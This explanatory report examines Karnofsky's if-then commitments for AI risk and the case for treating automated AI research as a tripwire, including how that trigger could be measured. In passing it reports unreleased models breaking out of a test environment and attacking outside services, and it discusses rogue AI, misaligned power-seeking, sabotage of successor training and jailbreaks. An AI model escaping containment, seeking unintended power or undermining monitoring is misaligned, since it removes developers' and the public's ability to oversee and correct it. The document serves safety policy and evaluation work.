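# Holden Karnofsky's If-Then Commitments and Automated AI Research as a Trigger for Stronger Safeguards

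## What an if-then commitment is

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer or regulator names a capability that would make a future model dangerous, says what protections such a model would need, and promises to delay development or release if those protections are not ready in time. Anthropic published a policy along these lines in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

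Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes the general form of these commitments rather than any one company's version. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published the paper on 13 September 2024. Karnofsky's formula is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", where "risk mitigations" means safeguards. The developer must delay deployment or development if that is the only way to keep the commitment. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, and a regulator could in principle enforce one.

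Karnofsky took the name "if-then commitments" from a paper he credits in his acknowledgements. In its first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and 22 colleagues asked major AI companies to promptly lay out if-then commitments, meaning specific safety measures they would take if specific "red-line capabilities" appeared in their systems. The commitments were meant to cover the period before governments had rules in place. Karnofsky also expects the content of those rules to come out of the commitments.

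The idea also circulated under the name "responsible scaling policy", or RSP, which is still the title of Anthropic's policy. In 2023 Karnofsky was at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that he had co-founded, and he worked with METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, to define such policies and argue for them in public. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, later named METR among the pioneers of the concept. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) announced on 29 April that he had left Open Philanthropy that day to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he had joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a member of its technical staff, which a company spokesperson confirmed. According to the *Holden Karnofsky* page of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he works at Anthropic mainly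 on the design of the Responsible Scaling Policy and on other preparations for highly advanced AI.

He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky disclosed the marriage and the financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI that he has through it. A reader might reasonably discount his hopes for voluntary commitments because of this. There seems to be less reason to discount his view that AI developers should face stricter rules than they would write for themselves, since that view runs against the interest he disclosed.

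### The weapons example

The September paper works through one commitment in full. It addresses the risk that a model might stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and few of those would want to. A model that could replace the adviser would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model.

The "if" of the commitment is the tripwire, the capability that triggers the rest (company policies tend to call it a capability threshold). Here a model crosses the tripwire when its interactive advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky illustrates this with a person who has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A "substantial" chance is, for instance, one better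 than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, though he cites for reference an estimate that Covid-19 would have cost $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. By these rough figures, a model that merely helps a trained biologist work faster does not cross the tripwire, and neither does one that gives a novice a 1 percent chance of success.

Developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether it has crossed the tripwire. In the ideal experiment, novices with a modest budget and access to the model would try to make the weapon, and researchers would compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes, ordered from the most informative to the most practical. Participants might attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty. A human expert might play the part of the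 model over a chat channel, which doesn't test a model but does show where advice matters most and whether the threat is real. The most practical substitute is to have a model answer questions on chemistry and biology. Most evaluations in 2024 were of this kind. A poor score suggests that the model is far from the tripwire, but a good score doesn't settle whether the model has crossed it.

Test results can mislead in other ways. A model may fail a test and later succeed once somebody prompts it better, trains it further or connects it to more tools. It may also pass because it has memorised similar problems. Developers can allow for some of this with a safety buffer, which means requiring the safeguards when evaluations suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's original policy, in which the company planned to evaluate its models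 at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods). It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model scaled up between two tests should still fall short of the real threshold.

Once a model crosses the tripwire, two safeguards apply. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the weapons advice, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Secure storage matters because anyone with the weights can run the model and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

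Neither safeguard is easy. In 2024 users could still "jailbreak" leading models, or talk them out of their restrictions with certain patterns of dialogue, and get help with nearly any task. To judge whether protection against this is good enough, Karnofsky suggests red teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to elicit the dangerous behaviour and certifies the protection only if the team fails. For storage, he points to guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, on the security a developer needs against different kinds of attacker. Open models, whose developers publish the weights, are a difficult case because anyone can strip out their protections with current technology. One could argue for forbidding open release past this tripwire, but Karnofsky does not commit to that position because open models can have large benefits.

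A developer that cannot supply the safeguards should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. In practice, this probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear. The required delay is much of what makes the commitment binding, because without it the developer would only be promising to try to supply the safeguards.

To help enforce the commitments, two of the company policies that Karnofsky reviewed included provisions for telling the board about results and commissioning outside audits. He thinks long-run success will probably depend on having qualified external auditors available and on legal backing.

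### The argument, and what Karnofsky concedes

Some people think a dangerous capability could arrive very soon, and others think it will take a very long time, if it comes at all. They are unlikely to agree on costly safeguards today, but they might agree on an if-then commitment about what should happen if a model could walk a novice through making a weapon. People worried about the capability would expect the commitment to bring important safeguards soon, while those who doubt it is near would expect to pay for some evaluations and little else.

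This seems right, but the compromise lasts only while both sides accept the same test. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has a tripwire capability, so the framework cannot be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent. He also grants that it is hard to know whether a specific risk outweighs the benefits a restriction would sacrifice. People who used to argue about dates may end up arguing about where the tripwire belongs and whether a model has crossed it. That is arguably a better argument, because evidence bears on it more directly.

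Commitments are also meant to help with planning. Evaluation designers learn what they need to test for, and a company can use its forecast of when a capability will arrive to work out how large its security and misuse-prevention teams must be by then. Anthropic, for example, has said that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Karnofsky hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safeguards because they cannot release powerful models without them.

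The weak point of if-then commitments is that the science behind them is immature. Karnofsky describes the work as "experimenting and prototyping", and says that many of the evaluations and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two. If extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume that the commitments would be developed enough to contain them. The commitments could also target the wrong dangers, since the most important risks may be ones that no one has thought of. They are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, because there is no single moment by which the safeguards must be ready. Karnofsky replies that many threats call for the same safeguards, such as strong security for model weights. This is a fair reply for threats that depend on theft, but it helps less with a danger that needs its own safeguard.

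Most of the weight rests on the expectation that voluntary practice will mature into regulation. Karnofsky sketches a timetable, counting from September 2024:

- During the first one to two years, more companies, governments and civil society institutions publish voluntary commitments. Organisations that already have them build the evaluations and safeguards, and learn what is practical.
- Starting in one to two years, attention shifts towards formal industry standards, third-party audits and oversight.
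- Perhaps as soon as two years or so, which would be the autumn of 2026, policymakers are in a position to write regulations based on the commitments that have proved workable.

The opening stage went roughly to plan, at least among companies. Karnofsky counted three with relatively detailed frameworks and sixteen that had announced an intention to write one. By the time of METR's later survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve had published policies. Publishing a policy is by far the easiest part, however, and Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Any given capability will also get cheaper to produce, which brings in more developers and makes it less likely that all of them will follow the same practices. He concludes that the framework needs regulation in the long run, which companies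 cannot enact themselves, and likely international coordination as well.

### The escape clause

If one developer stops at a tripwire and a rival does not, the careful developer falls behind, the danger arrives anyway, and the less careful rival has the most capable model. Karnofsky points out that most ways of reducing AI risk share this problem, and that weak security also causes it, because a thief who runs stolen weights carelessly gains the same advantage as the rival. His partial remedy for early voluntary commitments is an escape clause that lets a developer stop observing its commitment if an actor who does not observe it is close to building more capable models.

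METR had suggested more demanding language, which Karnofsky reproduces in a note. Under METR's wording, a developer may continue only if it has strong reason to think that others are moving ahead with comparably dangerous models and it has exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It must also work with governments on immediate limits on all developers, including itself, and tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe. Karnofsky's one-sentence version doesn't include these duties, which make continuing more burdensome for the developer.

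In 2024 Karnofsky hoped that the situation was not imminent, because a fairly small number of developers, all of which had shown interest in if-then commitments, seemed likely to build the next generation of leading models. But those developers are also one another's closest rivals, and a voluntary commitment leaves each of them to judge whether the others are keeping their word. The clause therefore loosens the commitment just when competition is fiercest and pausing would set a developer back the most. This became a practical problem in 2026, when Anthropic moved away from binding triggers.

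### The later Carnegie pieces

Two shorter articles give reasons for acting before the science is ready. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky likened the early commitments to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases to learn from it. Regulators of nuclear power and medicines can demand quantified evidence because they deal with limited and well-defined risks, whereas AI risk management could take decades to reach that standard. He suggested that critics look less at rigour and more at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the questions they have listed as open. But a company can also weaken a promise by revising it. Anthropic had by then already published a revised policy with many changes meant to add flexibility, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a company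 made a change because it learned something or because it wanted to drop a burden.

*AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (6 January 2025) describes how quickly AI has improved. Systems took about five years to match people on a well-known image recognition test launched in 2010. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which specialists score 65 percent, a model scored 59.5 percent four months after the test was published, and OpenAI's o1 beat the specialists less than three months later. Karnofsky admits that such benchmarks have flaws, but he thinks the trend is real and that policymakers can no longer count on AI having stable, well-understood limits.

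The September paper contains no tripwire for AI that does AI research. Karnofsky mentions in passing that company commitments also refer to cyberoffence, persuasion and models that could carry out high-stakes tasks autonomously, and he promises a further piece with criteria for choosing tripwires and a set of candidates. He published that piece on 10 December 2024, and the last of its six candidates is the automation of AI research and development.

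## Why automated AI research was proposed as a trigger

The companies that had published tripwires by December 2024 gave little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky wrote his December paper partly to supply that reasoning. He proposes five criteria for a good tripwire:

- If a developer widely deployed a model with the capability and took no special precautions, the model would pose a risk beyond those society already faces.
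- Cutting the risk to a low level could take difficult safeguards. Where quick, cheap measures are enough, developers can simply adopt them, and nobody needs an if-then commitment.
- Without the safeguards, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
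- The description of the capability can guide the design of a limit eval, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run and act on.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

Many candidates fail the damage criterion. AI might make fraud easier, for example, but early incidents could lead banks to spend more on detection before losses grew too large. Karnofsky and his collaborators made rough damage estimates for the threats they considered credible, though nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of them. His six candidates are AI that can advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon, help state programmes develop more advanced ones, raise a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services, greatly speed up the discovery of software vulnerabilities, make professional persuasion far more cost-effective, or automate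 or dramatically accelerate AI R&D.

### Two ways to cross the tripwire

A system crosses the AI R&D tripwire if it meets either of two conditions, which this report calls the substitution test and the acceleration test. A system meets the substitution test if it can do all the tasks of the major capability research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, for a similar total cost. The cost of a human researcher includes salary, benefits and computing power. A system meets the acceleration test if it leads, "by any mechanism", to a dramatic acceleration in AI capabilities compared with the pace of 2022–2024. Karnofsky chose those years because progress and investment were already high and good data exist.

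A system that writes code and runs experiments very well but cannot tell which experiments are worth running fails the substitution test, because people still have to make that choice. It probably meets the acceleration test if those people can now achieve in three months what used to take them a year. A system that can do everything the researchers do for the same money meets the substitution test. But if the company's chips are already running experiments around the clock, progress may continue at the old pace because the extra AI researchers have to wait for the same chips.

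Tom Davidson, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, had proposed a similar pair of warning signs in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One was a doubling in the pace of software progress, so that three years' worth at the 2020–2023 rate took under 18 months. The other was AI that could perform a wide range of difficult AI R&D tasks on its own. He expected the measured pace to give enough warning if progress accelerated gradually, and he added the task-based sign in case it accelerated suddenly. Davidson meant both signs to appear before AI could do all the work of a research team. Karnofsky's substitution test would be met much closer to the point of danger, so a developer who relied on it would need a larger safety buffer.

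### The reasons for it

The main reason is a feedback loop. Karnofsky estimates that in 2024 each of the top teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers. A developer can run many copies of a model, so a model that could do their work might equal adding hundreds of thousands more people. The copies would build better models, which would in turn be better at research.

If automating AI research made progress dramatically faster, AI could become vastly better than people at the tasks the other tripwires cover, and at military R&D, before anyone had prepared. Training methods could also change so quickly that models became more likely to develop dangerous goals of their own, a risk Karnofsky calls rogue AI. A company or country a few months ahead could end up with far more capable models than anyone else, which would upset the balance of power and reward whoever had raced ahead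 with the least care.

Karnofsky also sees skill at AI R&D as an early sign of research ability in other fields, such as robotics and surveillance. Research ability will probably appear in AI R&D first, because developers have strong reasons to train their models for it, experiments give fast feedback, and the work needs little physical presence. He adds that skill at AI R&D could indicate general problem-solving ability. A model that can carry a long research project through unexpected setbacks, perhaps in coordination with other models, may be able to do the same for a malicious user or in pursuit of its own goals.

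Neither of these reasons depends on the feedback loop, and Karnofsky notes that AI R&D evaluations may deserve priority even for someone who dismisses the loop. But while an early sign of other abilities is a good reason to test for those abilities, it is much less clearly a reason to delay a model or pay for the most expensive safeguards. The case for a tripwire that requires such measures therefore depends mainly on the loop.

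### Whether more researchers would mean faster progress

Davidson used a toy example to show when the loop accelerates. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and three papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers finish in two months, and progress speeds up even though ideas have become harder to find. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down. The loop therefore accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before. Davidson reported that data on image-recognition algorithms from Epoch AI, a research organisation, met this condition by a very small margin, but he warned that the data were noisy and might not carry over to other kinds of AI.

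The example counts only research labour. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the other inputs as well, including chips and data. They represent AI progress as a chain of causes and give each link an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. They then ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in the human workforce or the supply of chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in the version they calibrate it requires that:

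*return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency > 1*

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computation to reach the same capability. The authors set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They put the response of capabilities at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The condition then holds only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

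Cunningham and colleagues can only roughly estimate how much each point adds to engineers' productivity, because there is hardly any direct evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could become self-sustaining in the near future.

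This result is sensitive to its inputs. The authors also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the required gain falls to about 7 percent a point, below the 9 percent estimate. Research effort has probably been growing faster lately too, which would push the requirement back up. On the other hand, the authors cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would give only about 4 percent a point. The calibration is some evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026, but we can infer little from it about how far off one is.

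In the model, full automation also doesn't necessarily bring acceleration. If research needs both labour and experiments, and the chips for experiments are scarce, additional labour becomes less and less useful. AI might also improve some algorithms very quickly, producing a growth spurt that fades once the algorithms it cannot improve limit overall progress. A spurt could still meet Karnofsky's acceleration test, which requires dramatic progress but doesn't require it to sustain itself.

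AI might instead get rapidly better at narrow, easily checked work such as optimising code, without improving as fast at messier tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would weaken Karnofsky's argument somewhat, because several of the dangers he lists depend on broad abilities. It would probably improve AI's ability to carry out cyber operations more than its ability to persuade, since much of the work in cyber operations is programming.

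Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best case that the loop could continue despite these limits, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They accept that progress would be slower because a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel and because training a new generation of models could take months. But they reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so automated researchers could run more and more of them on the same chips.

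Davidson had already addressed the delay caused by training in his 2023 talk. A company whose researchers have found a 10,000-fold improvement in software can train its next model for one month instead of three and still keep a gain of more than 3,000-fold. Many improvements, including better prompts and tools, don't require training from scratch. Davidson considered the need for large experiments the strongest objection, but he still thought that software progress could become ten times faster. At that speed, one year would bring a jump almost as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He added that even a loop that later died out could go through a period like this.

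Much of the disagreement is about whether ideas tested with little compute on small models still work on large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. If this continues, automated researchers could discover better algorithms that bring little benefit until the company gets more chips. The evidence on recent progress is mixed. According to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a steeper trend for its latest models. The loop looks plausible enough to prepare for, but nobody has shown that it will happen.

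### How well it meets the criteria

The threat model is plausible but requires several steps. Automation has to speed up AI progress, and that acceleration has to produce dangerous capabilities or rogue behaviour faster than people can respond. Karnofsky's criterion also concerns a widely deployed model, whereas a company could start the feedback loop without releasing anything. There is more evidence for the worry about rogue AI than there was in 2024. IFP describes how several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. This was a failure of control, but far short of a model seeking power over the world.

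AI R&D easily meets the criterion of difficult safeguards, as the next part explains. It only partly meets the limit-eval criterion, because assessing real research tasks can take months and large amounts of computing power.

Automated AI research fits the damage criterion least well. For biological weapons, Karnofsky cites the trillions of dollars lost in the Covid-19 pandemic, and for software vulnerabilities, the 2017 NotPetya attack, which cost an estimated $10 billion. He gives no dollar figure for AI R&D. He calls its risks, particularly rogue AI and global power imbalances, "speculative and highly debatable", and notes that the stakes have led some people to talk about extinction. Extinction would exceed $100 billion in damage, but the criterion also requires a nontrivial likelihood, which there is no good way to estimate. In principle, the safeguards should also prevent more damage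 than they cost, including the cost of delayed benefits. Those benefits could be unusually large here, since Karnofsky expects automated AI research to bring extreme benefits as well as extreme risks.

The timing criterion is now the easiest to satisfy. In 2024, Karnofsky could say only that developers would probably pursue the capability. IFP reports that by 2026, leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic had estimated that AI R&D would be fully automated by 2028. A simple METR forecast gave a later date, 2032, for the automation of over 99 percent of AI R&D tasks.

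### What would have to be in place

In the weapons example, the "then" is two fairly definite requirements. For AI R&D, Karnofsky more tentatively lists preparations that "might be important", because so many different risks could follow at once.

Karnofsky suggests a framework for regulatory oversight and international coordination. He thinks a race could even create a danger of violent conflict, because a lead in AI could reinforce itself and developers depend on scarce resources such as chip factories. He also wants security strong enough to protect model weights from well-resourced espionage programmes, because a state that had fallen far behind could steal them and quickly catch up, or even pull ahead by spending more on automated research. Finally, developers might need a plan for avoiding and detecting misaligned power-seeking, which means attempts by a model to gain power its developers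 did not intend it to have. Ideally, a wide consensus of alignment researchers would support the plan.

A single company could not deliver everything on Karnofsky's list. It can write a plan for handling misaligned models and spend heavily on security, but it would probably need government help to protect against a determined state, and it cannot create regulation, a treaty or agreement among outside researchers. IFP recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies help set security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility. It also proposes using US-China talks to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth. If a developer promised to pause until the whole list was in place, other people would decide when the pause ended, and it might never end.

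One alternative is a less absolute "then" response. IFP proposes giving companies that exceed a threshold incentives to move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. Davidson wanted companies to pause if they lacked the protections on his list, but they could arrange some of these themselves. They could monitor AI systems closely enough to stop them from sabotaging the training of their successors, and publish a limit on how fast they believed they could safely advance.

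Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, also concentrate on what developers can do. They recommend four safeguards:

- Developers keep a thorough understanding of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe, even as AI takes over the work.
- They detect AI agents inside the company that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting training runs that nobody approved.
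- They quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks.
- They protect critical AI software from theft by insiders and outsiders.

These four safeguards overlap with Karnofsky's list on security and partly on rogue AI, where they are more specific about what people inside the company should be able to see. Disclosure to a government falls far short of government oversight, but a company can start it without waiting for a law. None of the four would settle a race between companies or countries, which is a large part of what Karnofsky fears.

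Clymer and colleagues also distinguish a threshold for automation from one for rapid improvement, and note that a developer may not reach both at the same time. This resembles the distinction between the substitution and acceleration tests, and it lets a developer match each safeguard to the relevant danger. Security is the hardest of the four to delay. They judge that the necessary level of security goes far beyond what AI companies had in 2025 and would take years to build, so a developer would have to start well before its evaluations showed a model near the tripwire.

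## Why the trigger is hard to measure

The security work takes years, so a developer needs good evidence of how close its models are to the tripwire long before they reach it. Easy tests, like the weapons questions described earlier, can only show that a model is still far away.

A model that cannot repair a simple bug in a training program cannot do the work of a research team, so the developer can stop worrying for now. But the developer learns very little from a successful repair, because a research team does many harder things. Karnofsky warns that as models improve, easy evaluations will provide neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger.

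This is why Karnofsky wants a limit eval, the hardest usable test, for each tripwire. It is a backstop in case capabilities advance quickly. It also guides the design of cheaper tests, since designers can use any test that they can argue a model would have to pass to do well on the limit eval. A model that passed the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, because success in a controlled setting doesn't guarantee success in the real world. But there would be no practical way left to check, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and bring in the safeguards.

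For the weapons tripwire, the limit eval is the harmless version of the novice experiment, which could use, for example, a pathogen that doesn't spread between people. For persuasion, researchers would compare the cost of changing a vote through an AI-led campaign with the cost through traditional methods such as television advertising. For AI R&D, Karnofsky offers only "some possible strategies", which are to give models tasks based on real research work and to watch overall AI progress for signs of acceleration. Neither is a single experiment whose result would oblige a developer to act.

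In a full test of substitution, a company might give a model the entire workload of a capability research team for several months, with the same computing budget, and compare the results with those of the human team. This would be slow and expensive. It would also be hard to do safely, because a model that succeeded would have done real capability research, and the company would already have the improved AI that the safeguards were supposed to precede. Giving the model an AI safety problem instead would reduce this danger, but the company would then have to assume that skill at safety research carries over to capability research.

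### Tasks taken from research work

Developers can draw smaller tasks from the daily work of academic researchers and company engineers. But the key tasks take a long time to assess, partly because, as Karnofsky noted, R&D is dynamic. A researcher's choice of experiment may look foolish at first and turn out well months later. Karnofsky still thought that developers could, with time, build practical evaluations that represent most of human experts' skills. His early examples were MLE-bench, MLAgentBench and RE-Bench, which tests AI agents on research engineering problems.

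Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks of this kind mainly test software engineering, and are much less informative about how well AI generates research ideas or decides which to pursue. It is also unclear how much faster a company would work with a high-scoring AI, since people have to fit it into their existing routines. A system could therefore do very well on such a benchmark and still fail the substitution test.

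Anthropic has repeated one task of this type with each new model. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (Anthropic, June 2026), describes the task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026.

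The 2025 result was mildly reassuring because the model had not yet matched a skilled person on a small, well-defined piece of research. The 2026 result is not reassuring, but it also doesn't show that the model could replace a research team, because Anthropic chose the goal and the measure of success in advance. Karnofsky expected easy tests to leave developers in this position.

Other tests have become too easy to measure further progress. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning they scored close to 100 percent. Saturation seems to be common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that evaluations meant to be challenging for years become saturated within months. *Evaluating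 Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites research that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

METR measures how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a person would need, and this measure has a similar limit. METR found that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours (two working days), near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Some of the research that matters for the tripwire takes months. Extrapolating to it is risky because trends on short tasks may not hold for long ones, as Clymer and colleagues note.

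Developers might learn more from the tests they already have, because the way a model solves an easy problem reveals something about its wider abilities. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* describes an experiment in which an AI judge saw only correct solutions to easy problems in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The judge compared different models' solutions in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder problems. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as capable as the average earlier one.

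However, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is a serious weakness in a warning system, because a developer would most need the warning when a new kind of model appears. The method also predicts scores on harder benchmark problems, which are still very different from months of research.

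The alternative is to make the tests more like research. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic puts into production.

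Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. Since Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice was poor, these scores don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between models is more informative, though it depends on Claude judging fairly between another copy's ideas and a person's.

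### Watching the pace of progress

Even a good set of human research tasks could miss AI that speeds up research without working like a human researcher. Karnofsky suggests that models might instead gain "different, complementary capabilities" with a similar effect on progress. Developers could catch this by tracking how fast their models improve, without having to predict how AI would speed up research. But they would have to decide how much acceleration counts as "dramatic", measure the earlier pace, and work out whether AI caused the difference.

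Karnofsky says specifying a tripwire can require choosing a number, and he treats such figures as examples that a developer can adjust to its own tolerance for risk. This is reasonable in a sketch, but it means two companies could word their tripwires identically, choose different numbers, and act at very different points.

Davidson (2025) proposes numerical thresholds in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. He considers AI dangerous when it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. To leave a margin, he sets the warning sign at twice that period's pace, or three years' worth of progress in 18 months, with AI plausibly the reason. For example, suppose better software in 2020–2023 halved the computation needed to train a model of a given ability each year. Three years of progress would then be three halvings, so the company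 should act if the computation needed falls to one-eighth within 18 months.

Davidson chose such a long stretch of progress so that one lucky period would be less likely to trigger the rule, but this also makes the rule slower to trigger. If a company's pace of progress suddenly tripled, it would take nine months for the previous 18 months to contain three years' worth of progress at the old pace. By then, the company would have made 27 months' worth since the speedup. He allows a shorter version, one year's worth in six months, when AI is highly likely to be the cause. In the same scenario, that version would take three months to trigger.

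Davidson backs up this rule with a task-based sign. He suggests ten tasks, chosen so that the company could argue that a model unable to do five of them would not significantly speed up progress. Karnofsky's cheaper evaluations use the same logic and have the same weakness once models start to pass.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the size of the increase. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. That date falls inside the 2022–2024 period Karnofsky uses as his baseline, so the baseline contains two different speeds. The table shows what happens if a company defines "dramatic" as a doubling, assuming the slower pace went back to the start of 2022.

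| Baseline | Pace since April 2024, compared with the baseline | Further speed-up needed to reach a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 1.9 times | about 5 percent |
| All of 2022–2024 | nearly 1.6 times | nearly 30 percent |
| After April 2024 | the same | 100 percent |

Using the same index, a company that chose the first baseline would be about to cross the tripwire, while one that chose the last would be far from it. The difference in baselines also explains how Epoch AI could report a large speed-up in 2024 while, as IFP notes, its benchmarking showed no recent one as of August 2026. Karnofsky's three-year average is a defensible compromise, but a company that adopts it should publish the number it calculates, because otherwise it could choose its baseline after seeing the results.

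The index also cannot show why progress sped up. AI-written code probably doesn't explain the 2024 speedup, at least at Anthropic, where Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code until early 2025. Companies could have sped up progress by spending more on computing power or by finding better training methods themselves. In either case, the world would have less time to prepare, but AI would not have crossed the tripwire, which requires AI to cause the acceleration.

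An index of overall capability can also understate what AI contributes. According to the slides for Davidson's 2023 talk, *AI accelerating AI progress*, about half of recent progress came from better software and much of the rest from more computing power. If AI doubled the pace of software progress and nothing else changed, overall progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. The company would have reached Davidson's warning sign even though the pace of progress on a general index had not doubled.

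Davidson expects the cause of a faster pace to be fairly obvious to people inside the company. Where it isn't, he recommends staff surveys and randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI. He also wants the company to pause, at least temporarily, while it investigates the cause. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. If a rule required proof of AI's role before any pause, development could continue while people argued about the cause.

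Surveys and trials measure how productive staff are, but more productive staff do not necessarily speed up AI progress. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining surveys and trials with records of how many researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, and how the company divides its computing power and R&D budget. If the pace of progress doubled while headcount and computing power grew at their usual rates, AI would be a much more likely cause than if the company had also doubled its spending.

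### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic has published more of this evidence than outsiders had in 2024, but the figures seem to conflict. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026 and "led" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August. Yet Anthropic's September system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, found no sustained twofold acceleration that the company could attribute to AI.

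The first figure is a share of code by author. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do. Engineers still direct and review much of the work, and a person who specifies a program in detail and checks it afterwards has done a good part of the job without writing any code.

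The 26 percent figure is closer to the substitution test because it concerns who leads the work. It has risen from under 1 percent in February. But Claude led this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, 26 percent is well short of all a research team's tasks. Anthropic also reported in June that Claude still lagged far behind people in choosing goals, which is probably among the last parts of the job that AI would take over.

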